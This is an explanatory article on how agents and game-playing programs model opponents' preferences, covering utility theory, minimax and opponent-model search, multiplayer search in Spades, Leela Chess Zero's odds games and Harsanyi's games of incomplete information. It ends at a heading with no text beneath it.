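# How agents model other agents' preferences and objectives in strategic settings

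## What it means to model another agent's goals

Opponent modelling is the practice of predicting what another agent will do by building a representation of it. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a football-playing robot. The agent that makes the prediction is the modeller, and the agent it predicts is the modelled agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of methods from computer science, defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the modelled agent, such as its next action, its style of play or its goal. The word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and similar contests, but Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, note that such models matter just as much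 where players cooperate.

Many opponent models predict another agent's actions from its goal. The modeller assumes that the other agent has a particular goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Usually the modeller also assumes that the goal stays the same throughout the interaction. Understanding how these models work, and when it is safe to assume a fixed goal, requires a few ideas from economics and game theory.

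### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from best to worst, such as tea over coffee and coffee over water. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. When the outcome of each option is certain, only the order of these numbers affects the choice. An agent that scores the three drinks 3, 2 and 1 will choose the same drink as one that scores them 100, 2 and 1.

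Gambles give the numbers more to do. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926, as the decision-theory text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about its utility function than the order of the outcomes. A simpler version of the idea came from von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Give tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. Now offer the agent either a certain cup of coffee or a gamble that yields tea with probability $p$ and water otherwise, and adjust $p$ until the agent does not mind which it gets. If that happens at $p = 0.7$, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of any gamble is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

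$$EU = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots + p_n u(x_n)$$

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not be circular. A small enough change in probabilities must not reverse a strict preference, and neither must mixing the same third gamble into both options. If the agent meets these conditions, it has a utility function such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Otherwise, no such function exists, and any function a modeller assigns to the agent will mispredict some of its choices.

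The values of 1 for tea and 0 for water were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by a positive number $a$ and add any number $b$, each gamble's expected utility becomes $a \cdot EU + b$, so the order of the gambles does not change. The function is otherwise fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls it "unique up to positive affine transformation". Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in the size of the degree and the position of zero. So even a modeller who has recovered another agent's utility function perfectly cannot tell from it whether that agent wants the tea more than the modeller does.

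An evaluation function estimates how good a position is for a given player. A chess program uses one where its search stops, because it cannot search every line of play to the end of the game. A crude version adds up the player's pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts the other side's total. Two players who both want to win can have different evaluation functions. If one of them overrates bishops, a modeller who knows only that this player wants to win will not foresee the bad trades that result. Goodman and Lucas make a related point about asymmetric games, in which the modeller's own evaluation function may be a poor guide to the opponent's.

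### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) describes a game as a mathematical model of interactive decision making, in which each player tries to get the best outcome, knowing that the others are doing the same. A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face. Machine learning researchers call it a policy. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, one strategy is to play whatever would have beaten the other player's last move, and another is to pick at random.

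Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The modeller doesn't need to infer the opponent's utility function, because it is the modeller's own with the sign reversed. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. A buyer and a seller, for example, both lose if the sale falls through.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, then paper averages $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a round, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25. The best response is therefore to play paper every time. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players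 choose each move a third of the time, and neither can gain by switching. Everyone in a country driving on the left is also an equilibrium, since no driver gains by switching sides alone.

A player can use an equilibrium strategy instead of modelling the particular opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, Goodman and Lucas explain, this strategy assumes a perfectly rational opponent and gives up some of the chance to exploit a flawed one. Against the rock-lover above, the equilibrium player averages 0 per round and the modeller averages 0.25. But if the rock-lover switches to scissors, the modeller, who has settled on paper, loses every round. Outside zero-sum games, even computing an equilibrium requires the other players' utility functions, or at least probabilities over them. Game theorists call a player's private information its "type".

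### What an agent does and what it wants

Suppose a neighbour has recorded a driver turning left at the same junction on thirty weekday mornings. The neighbour can predict the next morning's turn without knowing where the driver is going. If the council then closes the road on the left, the notes either provide no basis for a prediction or suggest a left turn the driver can't make, because they include no morning when turning left was impossible.

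A goal predicts an agent's behaviour only when combined with a decision rule and some account of what the agent believes. Suppose the neighbour knows that the driver works at the hospital and can use a map to find two detours there. The one through town takes nine minutes and has a toll, while the ring road takes fourteen and is free. To predict the driver's route, the neighbour also needs to know how the driver chooses between them, perhaps by taking the fastest or the cheapest. The neighbour must also know whether the driver has heard about the closure, because a driver who hasn't will turn left anyway, meet the barrier and come back.

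The thirty left turns do little to reveal the driver's destination or preferences. The hospital, the school and the station may all lie along that road, and while it was open, a driver in a hurry and a driver who hates tolls would both have taken it. Inferring objectives from play involves the same difficulty of telling goals apart from decision rules. Predicting from the record of turns alone, however, requires no assumption about whether the driver is sensible. As long as each morning resembles the last, a count of past turns will predict the next one better than a mistaken theory that the driver is going to the hospital.

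Most of the methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey fall on one side of this divide. The oldest method on the behaviour side is "fictitious play", from 1951, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. Later methods make these frequencies depend on what happened just before. If a prediction depends on the last $n$ observations and each can take $m$ values, the modeller may have to keep $m^n$ separate records, which is 100,000 for five observations of ten values each. In type-based reasoning, the modeller starts with a list of complete behaviours instead of learning from nothing, and after each move shifts probability towards the ones that predicted it. Classification methods give the other player a label such as "aggressive", and the modeller then picks a reply prepared for such players.

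On the goal side, utility reconstruction assumes that the agent is maximising some unknown function and searches for one that fits its moves. Plan recognition looks for the goal that a series of actions serves. In one version from 2009, a goal remains possible only if some optimal plan for reaching it contains the observed actions in the observed order. By this test, the neighbour would keep the hospital, the school and the station on the list and rule out the airport. Recursive reasoning adds the modelled agent's own predictions about the modeller, the predictions nested within those, and so on. This nesting may not go far. Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis of a large body of human play that estimated the average depth at 1.5 steps. Two more families of methods fit the division less neatly. Graphical models represent an agent's information, decisions and preferences as a network, and group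 models predict the behaviour of a team as a whole.

Modelling another agent's goals lets the modeller predict what that agent will do in situations the modeller has never seen. Albrecht and Stone observe that it is hard to generalise from observed actions when the agent's preferences are unknown, and that the usual remedy involves assuming the agent is rational. Predictions about new situations then depend on an assumption that may be false.

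### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) defended crediting a chess program with wants by asking how a person playing against a computer should predict its moves. The player could follow the program's instructions, which Dennett called the design stance, or trace the electricity through the circuits, which he called the physical stance. Neither was practical for the best chess computers even then, because they were too complex for their own designers to predict. The remaining option was to work out which move would be most rational given certain goals, constraints and information, and to expect that move. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

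Dennett did not claim that the computer really has desires. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and the same person may take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it. In his later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), the intentional stance applies to any system whose behaviour it can predict, "whatever its innards". The same vocabulary of goals can therefore serve for poker players, companies and software, whether or not any of them has an inner life.

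The stance can fail, and Dennett calls its predictions "precarious". The modeller may have the goals or the information wrong, several moves may be equally good, or the modeller may be too weak a player to find the move a rational opponent would make. Dennett also noticed that after a failed prediction, people first suppose that the other party had not heard something or cared about different things, and only later question its rationality. That habit makes a model built on goals hard to refute. When the driver turns right for no visible reason, the neighbour can explain that single turn by a new destination, a false rumour of roadworks or poor judgement. Anyone who claims that an agent's preferences have changed has to rule out the other explanations, which is often difficult.

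### Who does the modelling

Rivals are the most obvious agents to model. In an example from Goodman and Lucas, a commander who believes that the enemy attacks at odds of three to one, when it actually waits for ten to one, will devote too much to defence. But their experiments in a simple war game suggest that a model is not always worth having. One of the two planning algorithms they tested, which builds a plan by making random changes and keeping the improvements, did better without an explicit opponent model when the opponent was unknown and computing time was short.

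Partners model each other because they often cannot agree on everything in advance. Albrecht and Stone describe robot footballers that join an unfamiliar team mid-game and must work out the current play and their own role from their teammates' movements.

Sometimes an agent has no opponent, but its environment models its goals, and the options it faces already depend on an estimate of what it wants. An auctioneer sets a reserve price by guessing what bidders would pay. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video or product to show, ranks options by an estimate of what a person likes. Albrecht and Stone mention interfaces that rearrange themselves around what the user seems to be trying to do. They also mention goal recognition design, in which the designer alters an environment so that anyone acting in it reveals their goal as early as possible.

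### Four claims inside one assumption

The stable-preference assumption is the idea that a modeller can find an agent's utility function once and go on using it. It contains four claims:

1. One utility function describes all the agent's choices in the interaction.
2. That function stays the same from the start of the interaction to the end.
3. It would be the same if nobody were modelling the agent.
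4. The modeller's own moves do not alter it.

Modelling another agent's goals can involve assuming that its preferences fit a utility function, that they stay fixed over time, and that they don't depend on who is watching. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others hold. If a driver prefers the coast road to the ring road, the ring road to the route through town, and the route through town to the coast road, no utility function can represent her preferences, even if they are stable and unaffected by observers. A driver who changes jobs in the middle of the month has one utility function before the change and another after it, for reasons unrelated to who is watching.

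Dependence on being modelled is harder to spot. Suppose an insurer's tracker is in the car from the first day, and the driver comes to care about a spotless braking record for its own sake. The insurer's data show consistent behaviour, but the driver would have had different preferences without the tracker. The effect of the modeller's own actions can be just as hard to detect. If the neighbour praised a café on the ring road before starting the notes, and the driver grew fond of going that way, the notes also show a constant preference, even though the neighbour helped create it. Studying the record more closely would not reveal the influence in either case.

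An agent can change its behaviour without changing its preferences. A driver who turns right because she has heard of roadworks still wants what she wanted yesterday. The same is true of a driver who takes a wrong turn to shake off a nosy neighbour. The neighbour draws the wrong inference, but all four claims remain true of her.

Most of the research that Albrecht and Stone reviewed assumed that an agent's behaviour stays fixed, which is a stronger assumption than fixed preferences. Of the 29 entries in their table of methods that reconstruct an agent's decision making, three allow the agent's behaviour to change, and all five that recover a utility function hold it fixed. The great majority of plan recognition methods assumed that the modelled agent did not know of the modeller. Albrecht and Stone also warn that probing an agent to learn about it may change its behaviour in unintended ways,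 a risk that they say had received little attention in the almost 20 years since researchers first pointed it out.

Bayesian updating, the standard way of shifting probability between candidate models, would not reveal that every candidate is wrong, because it only compares them with one another. Albrecht and Stone point out that all the probability can end up on a single model that is almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as that model gave a nonzero probability to each action the agent took.

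## Game-playing programs that assume an evaluation function for the opponent

Most chess programs use a single model of the opponent rather than comparing several candidates. This model is built into the search procedure, so a programmer can rely on it for years without thinking of it as a model.

### The opponent inside minimax

Minimax is the standard procedure for choosing a move in a two-player zero-sum game. The program builds a tree of alternating moves by itself and its opponent, as far ahead as time allows, and applies its evaluation function to the positions at the ends of the branches. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the move that is best for the program if it is the program's turn, or worst for the program if it is the opponent's.

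In an example game tree, the program can play L or R. After L, the opponent can choose L1, worth 2 to the program, or L2, worth 9. After R, the opponent can choose R1, worth 4, or R2, worth 5. Minimax gives L the value 2 and R the value 4, so the program plays R.

Taking the lowest number at the opponent's turn amounts to predicting that the opponent will pick it. An opponent would do so if it used the program's evaluation function with the sign reversed, because it would then score L1 at −2 and L2 at −9, and so prefer L1. In *Nosce Hostem*, a thesis on searching with opponent models, Donkers (2003) adds that minimax also assumes the opponent uses the program's search method, which he doubts is ever true outside endgames. Carmel and Markovitch (1994) complained in *The M\* Algorithm* that a minimax program therefore plays the same way against a novice as against an expert.

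The model has lasted because it can be wrong about the opponent without lowering the program's score. If the program plays R and the opponent blunders, the program gets 5 instead of 4. Sturtevant and Bowling (2006) point out in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* that minimax with a perfect evaluation function guarantees a minimum score against any opponent. Real evaluation functions are imperfect, so in practice the guarantee is only as reliable as the scores they assign to the positions where the search stops.

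A program that guarantees itself the best result against perfect play can still miss chances to beat a fallible opponent. Sturtevant and Bowling recall a game in which human observers thought the checkers program Chinook was winning, but it then moved into an obvious draw. Chinook had proved that the position was already a draw. Its search gave all drawing moves the same value, so it could not pick the one most likely to lead the opponent into a mistake.

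### Opponent-model search

In 1993 two research groups, working separately, gave the opponent an evaluation function of its own. Iida and colleagues worked in Maastricht, and Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa. In opponent-model search, the program uses its own function $V_0$ and a second function $V_{op}$ that it attributes to the opponent. Both measure how good a position is for the program, so the opponent wants $V_{op}$ to be low. At the opponent's turn, the program uses $V_{op}$ to predict the reply and $V_0$ to decide what that reply is worth:

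$$v_0(h) = v_0(h + m^*), \qquad m^* = \arg\min_m v_{op}(h + m)$$

Here $h$ is the position, $m$ is a possible reply and $m^*$ is the predicted reply. On its own turn, the program picks the move with the highest $v_0$, as in minimax. To find $v_{op}$ in longer trees, it runs an ordinary minimax search with the opponent's function.

Suppose the program believes that the opponent misjudges the replies to L:

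| Reply | Program's evaluation | Evaluation attributed to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 8 |
| L2 | 9 | 6 |
| R1 | 4 | 4 |
| R2 | 5 | 5 |

The program predicts that the opponent will answer L with L2, because 6 is lower than 8, and R with R1. L is now worth 9 and R is worth 4, so the program plays L. If the belief is wrong, the opponent answers with L1 and the program gets 2, whereas R would have given it at least 4.

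Iida and colleagues had names for the two sides of this bet. The possible gain is what the program wins over minimax if its model is right, here $9 - 4 = 5$. The risk is what it loses if the opponent really does share its evaluation function, here $4 - 2 = 2$. If the program puts probability $p$ on its model, L has the higher expected value when

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\text{risk}}{\text{risk} + \text{gain}} = \frac{2}{7}$$

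So the program needs only about 29% confidence. Donkers built this kind of weighing into the search. His probabilistic version uses several evaluation functions, each with a probability, and treats the opponent as if it chose one at random at every move according to those probabilities.

An older approach, which Reibman and Ballard published in 1983, assumed that the opponent shared the program's evaluation function but sometimes made mistakes. The better a reply was, the more likely the opponent was to choose it. With this model, the program above would play L if it expected a mistake more than one time in three. The threshold is higher than 29% because a mistake after R also helps the program. Donkers noted that, oddly, the opponent in this model foresees its later mistakes exactly, takes them into account when ranking its moves, and then makes them anyway.

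All these calculations assume that the program's own values are correct. The program and the opponent disagree about L2, and the opponent may be right. Opponent-model search tends to favor positions where they disagree, so the program can mistake a flaw in its own evaluation function for an opportunity. Both groups showed that opponent-model search never gives the current position a lower value than minimax does. Donkers points out that this result has no bearing on the quality of play unless the program knows the true values.

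Chess programs have databases that list the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. In the early 1990s, Jansen studied endings in which a computer with king and rook defended against a person with king and queen. The computer had access to every position's true value. Its side was theoretically lost, but the win is difficult for a person to carry out. When several defences were equally good, one of Jansen's methods chose the one that left the person with the smallest share of correct moves.

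### Models inside models, and the cost of searching with them

The opponent may also have a model of the program. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) therefore defines an opponent model as an evaluation function and a model of the other player, which has the same two parts. Its algorithm, M\*, starts with the innermost player, who uses plain minimax, and works outwards. With no nesting, M\* is minimax. With one level, it is opponent-model search, and with two, the program models an opponent who is modelling the program. The definition allows any depth of nesting, and game theory has its own treatment of infinitely nested beliefs.

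In the tree of L and R, extra levels change nothing, because the opponent moves last and its expectations about the program don't matter. Sang and Chen (2008), in *Beyond Minimax*, worked through a longer tree. Player A wants a high score on A's function, and player B wants a low score on B's. The outcome depends on what each of them knows:

| What the players know | A's score (high is good) | B's score (low is good) |
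|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's function | 4 | 7 |
| Only A knows the other's function | 10 | 3 |
| Both know, but A does not know that B knows | 3 | 8 |
| Both know, and A knows that B knows | 9 | 4 |

When each player knows the other's evaluation function but A is unaware that B knows A's, both do worse than when neither knew the other's function. A plays for the outcome worth 10. B knows A's function but assumes that A plays minimax, and leaves the expected path in the hope of a score of 2. A then doesn't move as B predicted, and they finish at an outcome that neither had planned. Sang and Chen object that M\* protects A only if A's knowledge includes everything B knows, and that B has no reason to cooperate with this requirement.

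M\* also makes the search slower. Minimax programs can search deeply because they skip, or "prune", much of the tree. Suppose a minimax program has found that R is worth 4 and then finds that L1 is worth 2. It doesn't need to examine L2, because the opponent can choose L1, so L is worth at most 2. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, is safe only because minimax assumes the opponent prefers whatever is worse for the program. If the opponent has a different evaluation function, it may not choose L1, so the program has to examine L2 with both functions.

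Carmel and Markovitch concluded that pruning with M\* is impossible in the general case, but they proved a condition under which it can be done. Knowing that the two evaluation functions are close helps. If they never differ by more than 1, the opponent values L1 at 3 or less. Any reply the opponent prefers to L1 must also score 3 or less on its function, so that reply is worth at most 4 to the program. L therefore can't beat R, and the program can stop searching L.

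The lost search depth weakens play considerably. In 1970, Slagle and Dixon tried an early related method on kalah, a game of moving stones between pits. It gave extra credit to positions with more than one good move. Donkers reports that it beat minimax by an average of 0.21 stones a game, whereas plain minimax gained 1.61 stones by searching one move deeper. Those searches were very shallow, so the exact ratio means little for modern programs. But Sturtevant and Bowling also concluded that, in two-player games generally, the gains from modelling the opponent did not make up for the lost depth. Donkers tested his methods on the board game Lines of Action, a chess endgame and the mancala game bao, and wrote that the applicability of opponent-model search was "clearly less than expected previously".

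Getting a model of the opponent was less of an obstacle, at least for simple opponents. Carmel and Markovitch's learning program inferred an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from its past moves. After a few examples, the learned model agreed almost perfectly with the opponent, as long as the opponent never changed and the learner's features included all those the opponent used.

### Three or more players

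With three players, minimax no longer has an obvious meaning, because a loss for one player may benefit either of the others. The usual replacement, max-n, gives each final position a list of scores, one per player, and assumes that everyone picks the move with the highest score for themselves. Sturtevant and Bowling illustrate it with a tree in which Player 1 chooses between three moves and Player 2 replies. Leaving out Player 3's scores, the options are:

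| Player 1's move | Possible results (Player 1, Player 2) |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) or (6, 1) |
| B | (6, 4) or (3, 5) |
| C | (6, 4) or (1, 4) |

Player 2 will choose (1, 3) after A and (3, 5) after B. After C, Player 2 gets 4 either way. Max-n usually breaks such ties by taking the option on the left, so it gives C a value of 6 for Player 1, who plays C. If Player 2 chooses the other option, Player 1 gets 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice between tied options couldn't change Player 1's payoff, since a tie for one player is also a tie for the other.

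A paranoid search assumes instead that all the other players are cooperating to minimize the program's score. This effectively reduces the game to two players, so alpha-beta pruning works again. In the example, the paranoid player chooses B, which gives at least 3. Sturtevant and Bowling find the assumption too pessimistic. It implies that rivals will coordinate perfectly and sacrifice their own scores to hurt the program.

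Max-n finds an equilibrium, but games with several players can have many equilibria with different values. If the other players are playing towards a different equilibrium, the program may get less than the lowest value it expected from any equilibrium. Max-n therefore lacks the safety that minimax has even when its opponent model is poor.

Sturtevant and Bowling measured the damage in Spades, a card game in which players first bid how many tricks they will take. A player who bids three and takes exactly three scores 30 points. Taking five scores 32, and taking two loses 30. Each extra trick, or overtrick, adds one point, but every ten overtricks lose the player 100 points. The experiment used one type of player that ignored its bid and tried to take as many tricks as possible, and another that tried to avoid overtricks. Each type had two versions, one that assumed its opponents were maximising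 tricks and one that assumed they were avoiding overtricks.

Three players sat at each table with seven cards each, all face up, and searched every hand to the end, so nothing was hidden except the others' preferences. The first to 300 points won. Each pairing of types played 100 games, and each game was repeated with the same cards in all six seating arrangements that included both types, for a total of 600. Two equally good types would each have won half the time. The player who avoided overtricks had the better strategy for these rules, but its advantage depended on the models:

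| Overtrick-avoider's model | Trick-maximiser's model | Games the overtrick-avoider won |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 59.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 53.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44.0% |

With both models wrong, the better strategy lost more often than it won. The overtrick-avoider also did worse when only its rival's model was wrong, because a trick-maximiser that assumes its opponents are trick-maximisers too plays differently from one that models them correctly. The overtrick-avoider had the rival's goal right but did not account for this mistaken assumption. Sturtevant and Bowling conclude that such second-level errors matter, but less than errors about the rival's goals. The evidence for that ranking is weak. Each win rate comes from 600 games, so chance alone could shift it by about four percentage points, and 59.0% and 53.5% differ by only 5.5 points.

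### A deliberately vague model

Sturtevant and Bowling addressed this with their algorithm, soft-max-n, by assuming less about opponents' preferences. Nearly all Spades players would rather make their bid than miss it, whatever they think of overtricks, and the algorithm uses only that preference. When the preference doesn't determine which move a rival will choose, the algorithm passes the set of all possible results up the tree. It rules out a move only if every possible result of that move is worse for the rival than every possible result of some other move.

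Suppose Players 1 and 2 have each bid one trick, and Player 1 has three moves. After the first, Player 2 can either take an overtrick while both players make their bids, or take exactly one trick and leave Player 1 with none. A trick-maximiser would choose the overtrick, and an overtrick-avoider would leave Player 1 with none. After the second move, Player 1 makes the bid only if Player 2 is an overtrick-avoider. The third move gives Player 1 a trick whatever Player 2 does. A max-n program that assumes Player 2 is a trick-maximiser gives the first and third moves the same value and may play the first. Soft-max-n identifies the third as the only move that guarantees Player 1 a trick.

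In a repeat of the Spades experiment, the overtrick-avoider with the vague model won 68.5% of its games against trick-maximisers that had modelled it correctly. It had won 53.5% with a wrong model and 74.7% with the right one. When the trick-maximisers modelled it incorrectly, it won 53.5% with the vague model, 44.0% with the wrong model and 59.0% with the right one. With the vague model, it won less than half its games only against other overtrick-avoiders that had modelled it correctly. It won 46.0% of those games, compared with 37.2% for a player that mistook these opponents for trick-maximisers.

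The vague model can become more precise during play. Sturtevant and Bowling represent each candidate model as a partial ordering, a list of statements that the player prefers one outcome to another, with nothing said about the remaining pairs. The program starts with the preferences that all the candidates share:

$$G(O_1, \dots, O_k) = O_1 \cap O_2 \cap \dots \cap O_k$$

After each move, the program reconstructs the outcomes that the opponent was choosing between. It deletes any candidate model of the opponent's preferences that ranks every outcome of some rejected move above every outcome of the chosen one. For example, a player who declines an available second overtrick is not maximising tricks, so the program rules out that objective. The remaining candidates then share more specific preferences, which the program uses in later hands.

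The test is strict because a player who chooses one outcome over another may not prefer it and may have picked at random. Over 900 hands with three candidate types, the program learned something about an opponent in about one hand in six. Games average 15 hands, so this is soon enough to affect the result, and Sturtevant and Bowling estimate that a correct inference adds 4 to 8% to the win rate. The third type was the hardest to rule out because it first made its own bid and then tried to make others miss theirs, so it often played like one of the other two.

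Sturtevant and Bowling proved that this method never deletes the right candidate, provided that it is on the list and all the players know the preferences that the candidates share. They warn that a human player will probably not match any candidate. A person's play may not fit any preference ordering, because it may depend on circumstances that the program can't observe. The program could then delete every candidate within a few hands and have no model of that player left.

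They planned to replace deletion with probabilities, which would stop one strange move from ruling out a candidate for good. But if deletion empties the list, it is clear that something is wrong with the candidates. With probabilities, most of the weight can end up on a bad model without that warning, as the case of Bayesian updating showed.

### Leela Chess Zero and the missing queen

The disappointing results for two-player games came mostly from contests that started level. Opponent models have done much better in odds chess, where the stronger side starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source chess program based on the design of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017. For each position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and the chances of a win, a draw or a loss. A tree search uses these estimates to choose which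 lines to explore.

A program that assumes a perfect opponent has little basis for choosing a move when it is a queen down, because every move loses. Suppose that in the tree above R1, R2 and L1 all lose for the program, while L2 wins. Minimax rates L and R equally, but L now carries no extra risk, so it is the better move if there is any chance that the opponent will choose L2. In real positions the search can still rank the losing moves, but it ranks them by how they fare against perfect play, and the top-ranked move may be the easiest for a person to beat. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about Leela, observes that in odds games it matters more to keep the tension in the position than to find the best moves, even if that means sacrificing more pawns.

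Chess programs have long had a crude setting for this, the "contempt factor", which makes a program avoid draws against weaker players and accept them against stronger ones. In 2023 Lc0 turned contempt into something closer to an opponent model. The user enters the difference between the two players' ratings on the Elo scale, where a strong amateur has about 2000 points and the best grandmasters about 2800. The program then adjusts its estimates of wins, draws and losses accordingly. For knight odds, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 for Lc0 and an advantage of 250 points. A later configuration for the public odds bots raised these to 3300 and 450. The setting doesn't change the network's initial estimates of which moves are promising, so its full effect requires a fairly long search.

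The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the odds bots on the chess site Lichess from his home computers. In the 2025 forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he wrote that the bots relied on contempt alone for their first year. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger. In the training games, a Leela network missing one of its pieces played against a network that had learned to imitate people from human games, such as Maia. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, explained in the thread that the two never swapped colours. The new network therefore learned to predict strong play for one colour and human play for the other. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that an early version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins,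 2 draws and 2 losses.

The search itself was still working against the model. In Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, Leela played queen-odds games against a fixed opponent and did worse when it looked too far ahead:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

An ordinary search returns to the same positions many times and gradually concentrates on the best moves for both sides. The longer it runs, the better the simulated opponent plays, until the search has refuted all of its own traps. Joshi's method, search-contempt, stops the simulated opponent from improving. Once the search has visited one of the opponent's positions a set number of times, it keeps choosing replies there in the proportions it has tried them so far. If by then it has tried a natural-looking mistake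 three times and the correct reply twice, it goes on choosing the mistake 60% of the time, however bad the mistake turns out to be. The program's own moves continue to improve. Joshi reports that the change raised the bots' rating against people online by about 150 Elo points.

This comparison isolates the effect of the opponent model better than the bots' match results, which also reflect new networks and faster hardware. The match results are still impressive. In November 2025, Leela played at blitz speed without a rook against human players at a club in Jerusalem, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166, though many were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. In blitz games at the same odds, Leela had won 39, drawn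 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14 (Lc0, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

The model can underestimate Leela's chances as well as overestimate them. According to Lc0, the bots treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. Leela therefore often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept draws in games they would probably have lost.

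Setting traps can damage a program's own position against a stronger player. Joshi gives an example from a game with no handicap, in which Leela played itself and fixed the imagined opponent's replies after only five visits. White could have kept the game level with a quiet rook move. Instead it pushed a pawn, because a brief look at the resulting position suggested a tiny advantage. A full evaluation put that position at −0.82 on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

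In odds games, the same habit leads Leela to avoid exchanges even when that worsens its position. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid a trade, and comments that an opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish the move. It is uncertain how much this weakens Leela's play, because the developers test the bots mainly against networks that imitate people. In the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a project member wrote that the bots' advantage over normal engines at odds is probably smaller, but still clear, when the opponent is a traditional engine. The people who beat Leela in Jerusalem simplified into winning endgames, and all of them had accuracy scores of at least 97% in their wins.

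## Uncertainty about what the other player wants

Donkers' probabilistic search assigned a probability to each of several evaluation functions the opponent might be using. In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi had already devised a more general game-theoretic way to reason about an opponent whose goals are unknown. His method also covers what the opponent believes.

### The opponent's type as a lottery

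In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considered two players who know their own utility functions but not each other's. Player 1's best move depends on what Player 2 wants, so Player 1 forms an expectation about Player 2's utility function. Player 2 does the same for Player 1, so Player 1 also needs an expectation about Player 2's expectation, and so on without end. With ten players, each would need 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones.

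Harsanyi avoided this regress by modeling what players don't know about each other as the outcome of a lottery. Before play begins, a chance move draws a type for each player, which includes the player's utility function. Each player sees only their own type, but they all know the lottery's probabilities, which economists call the common prior. Card games already work this way. In poker, for example, a player's type is their hand (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2023, *Opponent-model search in games with incomplete information*). Game theory could already handle hidden cards, so Harsanyi's lottery allowed it to handle hidden preferences too.

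A Bayesian equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game that includes the lottery. A strategy now gives an action for every type a player might turn out to be, and each type's action must be the best one given what that type believes. For player $i$ of type $t_i$, facing an opponent $j$, this means

$$s_i(t_i) \in \arg\max_a \sum_{t_j} P(t_j \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(a, s_j(t_j); t_i\big)$$

Here $P(t_j \mid t_i)$ is the probability that player $i$ gives to each type of opponent, and $s_j(t_j)$ is what that type does.

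Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. The entrant gets 0 if it stays out, 1 if the incumbent accommodates it by sharing the market, and −1 if the incumbent fights it with a price war. The firms play only once. A fighting type of incumbent prefers the price war, and an accommodating type prefers to share. If the entrant gives the fighting type probability $p$, entering is worth

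$$(1-p)(1) + p(-1) = 1 - 2p$$

In the Bayesian equilibrium, each type of incumbent does what it prefers, and the entrant enters if $p$ is less than one half.

Suppose that $p$ is 0.4, so that entering is worth 0.2. The entrant then discovers that the incumbent cut its prices sharply last year. If 80% of fighting types would have done this, and 30% of accommodating types, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fighting} \mid \text{price cut}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.32}{0.50} = 0.64$$

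Entering is now worth −0.28, so the entrant stays out. If the incumbent had not cut its prices, the probability that it was a fighting type would have fallen to 0.16, and entering would have been worth 0.68. The probability of a price cut was 0.5, so checking last year's prices raises the entrant's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.34.

This calculation assumes that the incumbent wants the same things this year as last year. In Harsanyi's model, chance draws each type once, before play, and only the other players' beliefs about it change afterwards. The calculation also ignores the possibility that an accommodating incumbent might cut prices to gain a reputation for fighting.

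### Beliefs about beliefs

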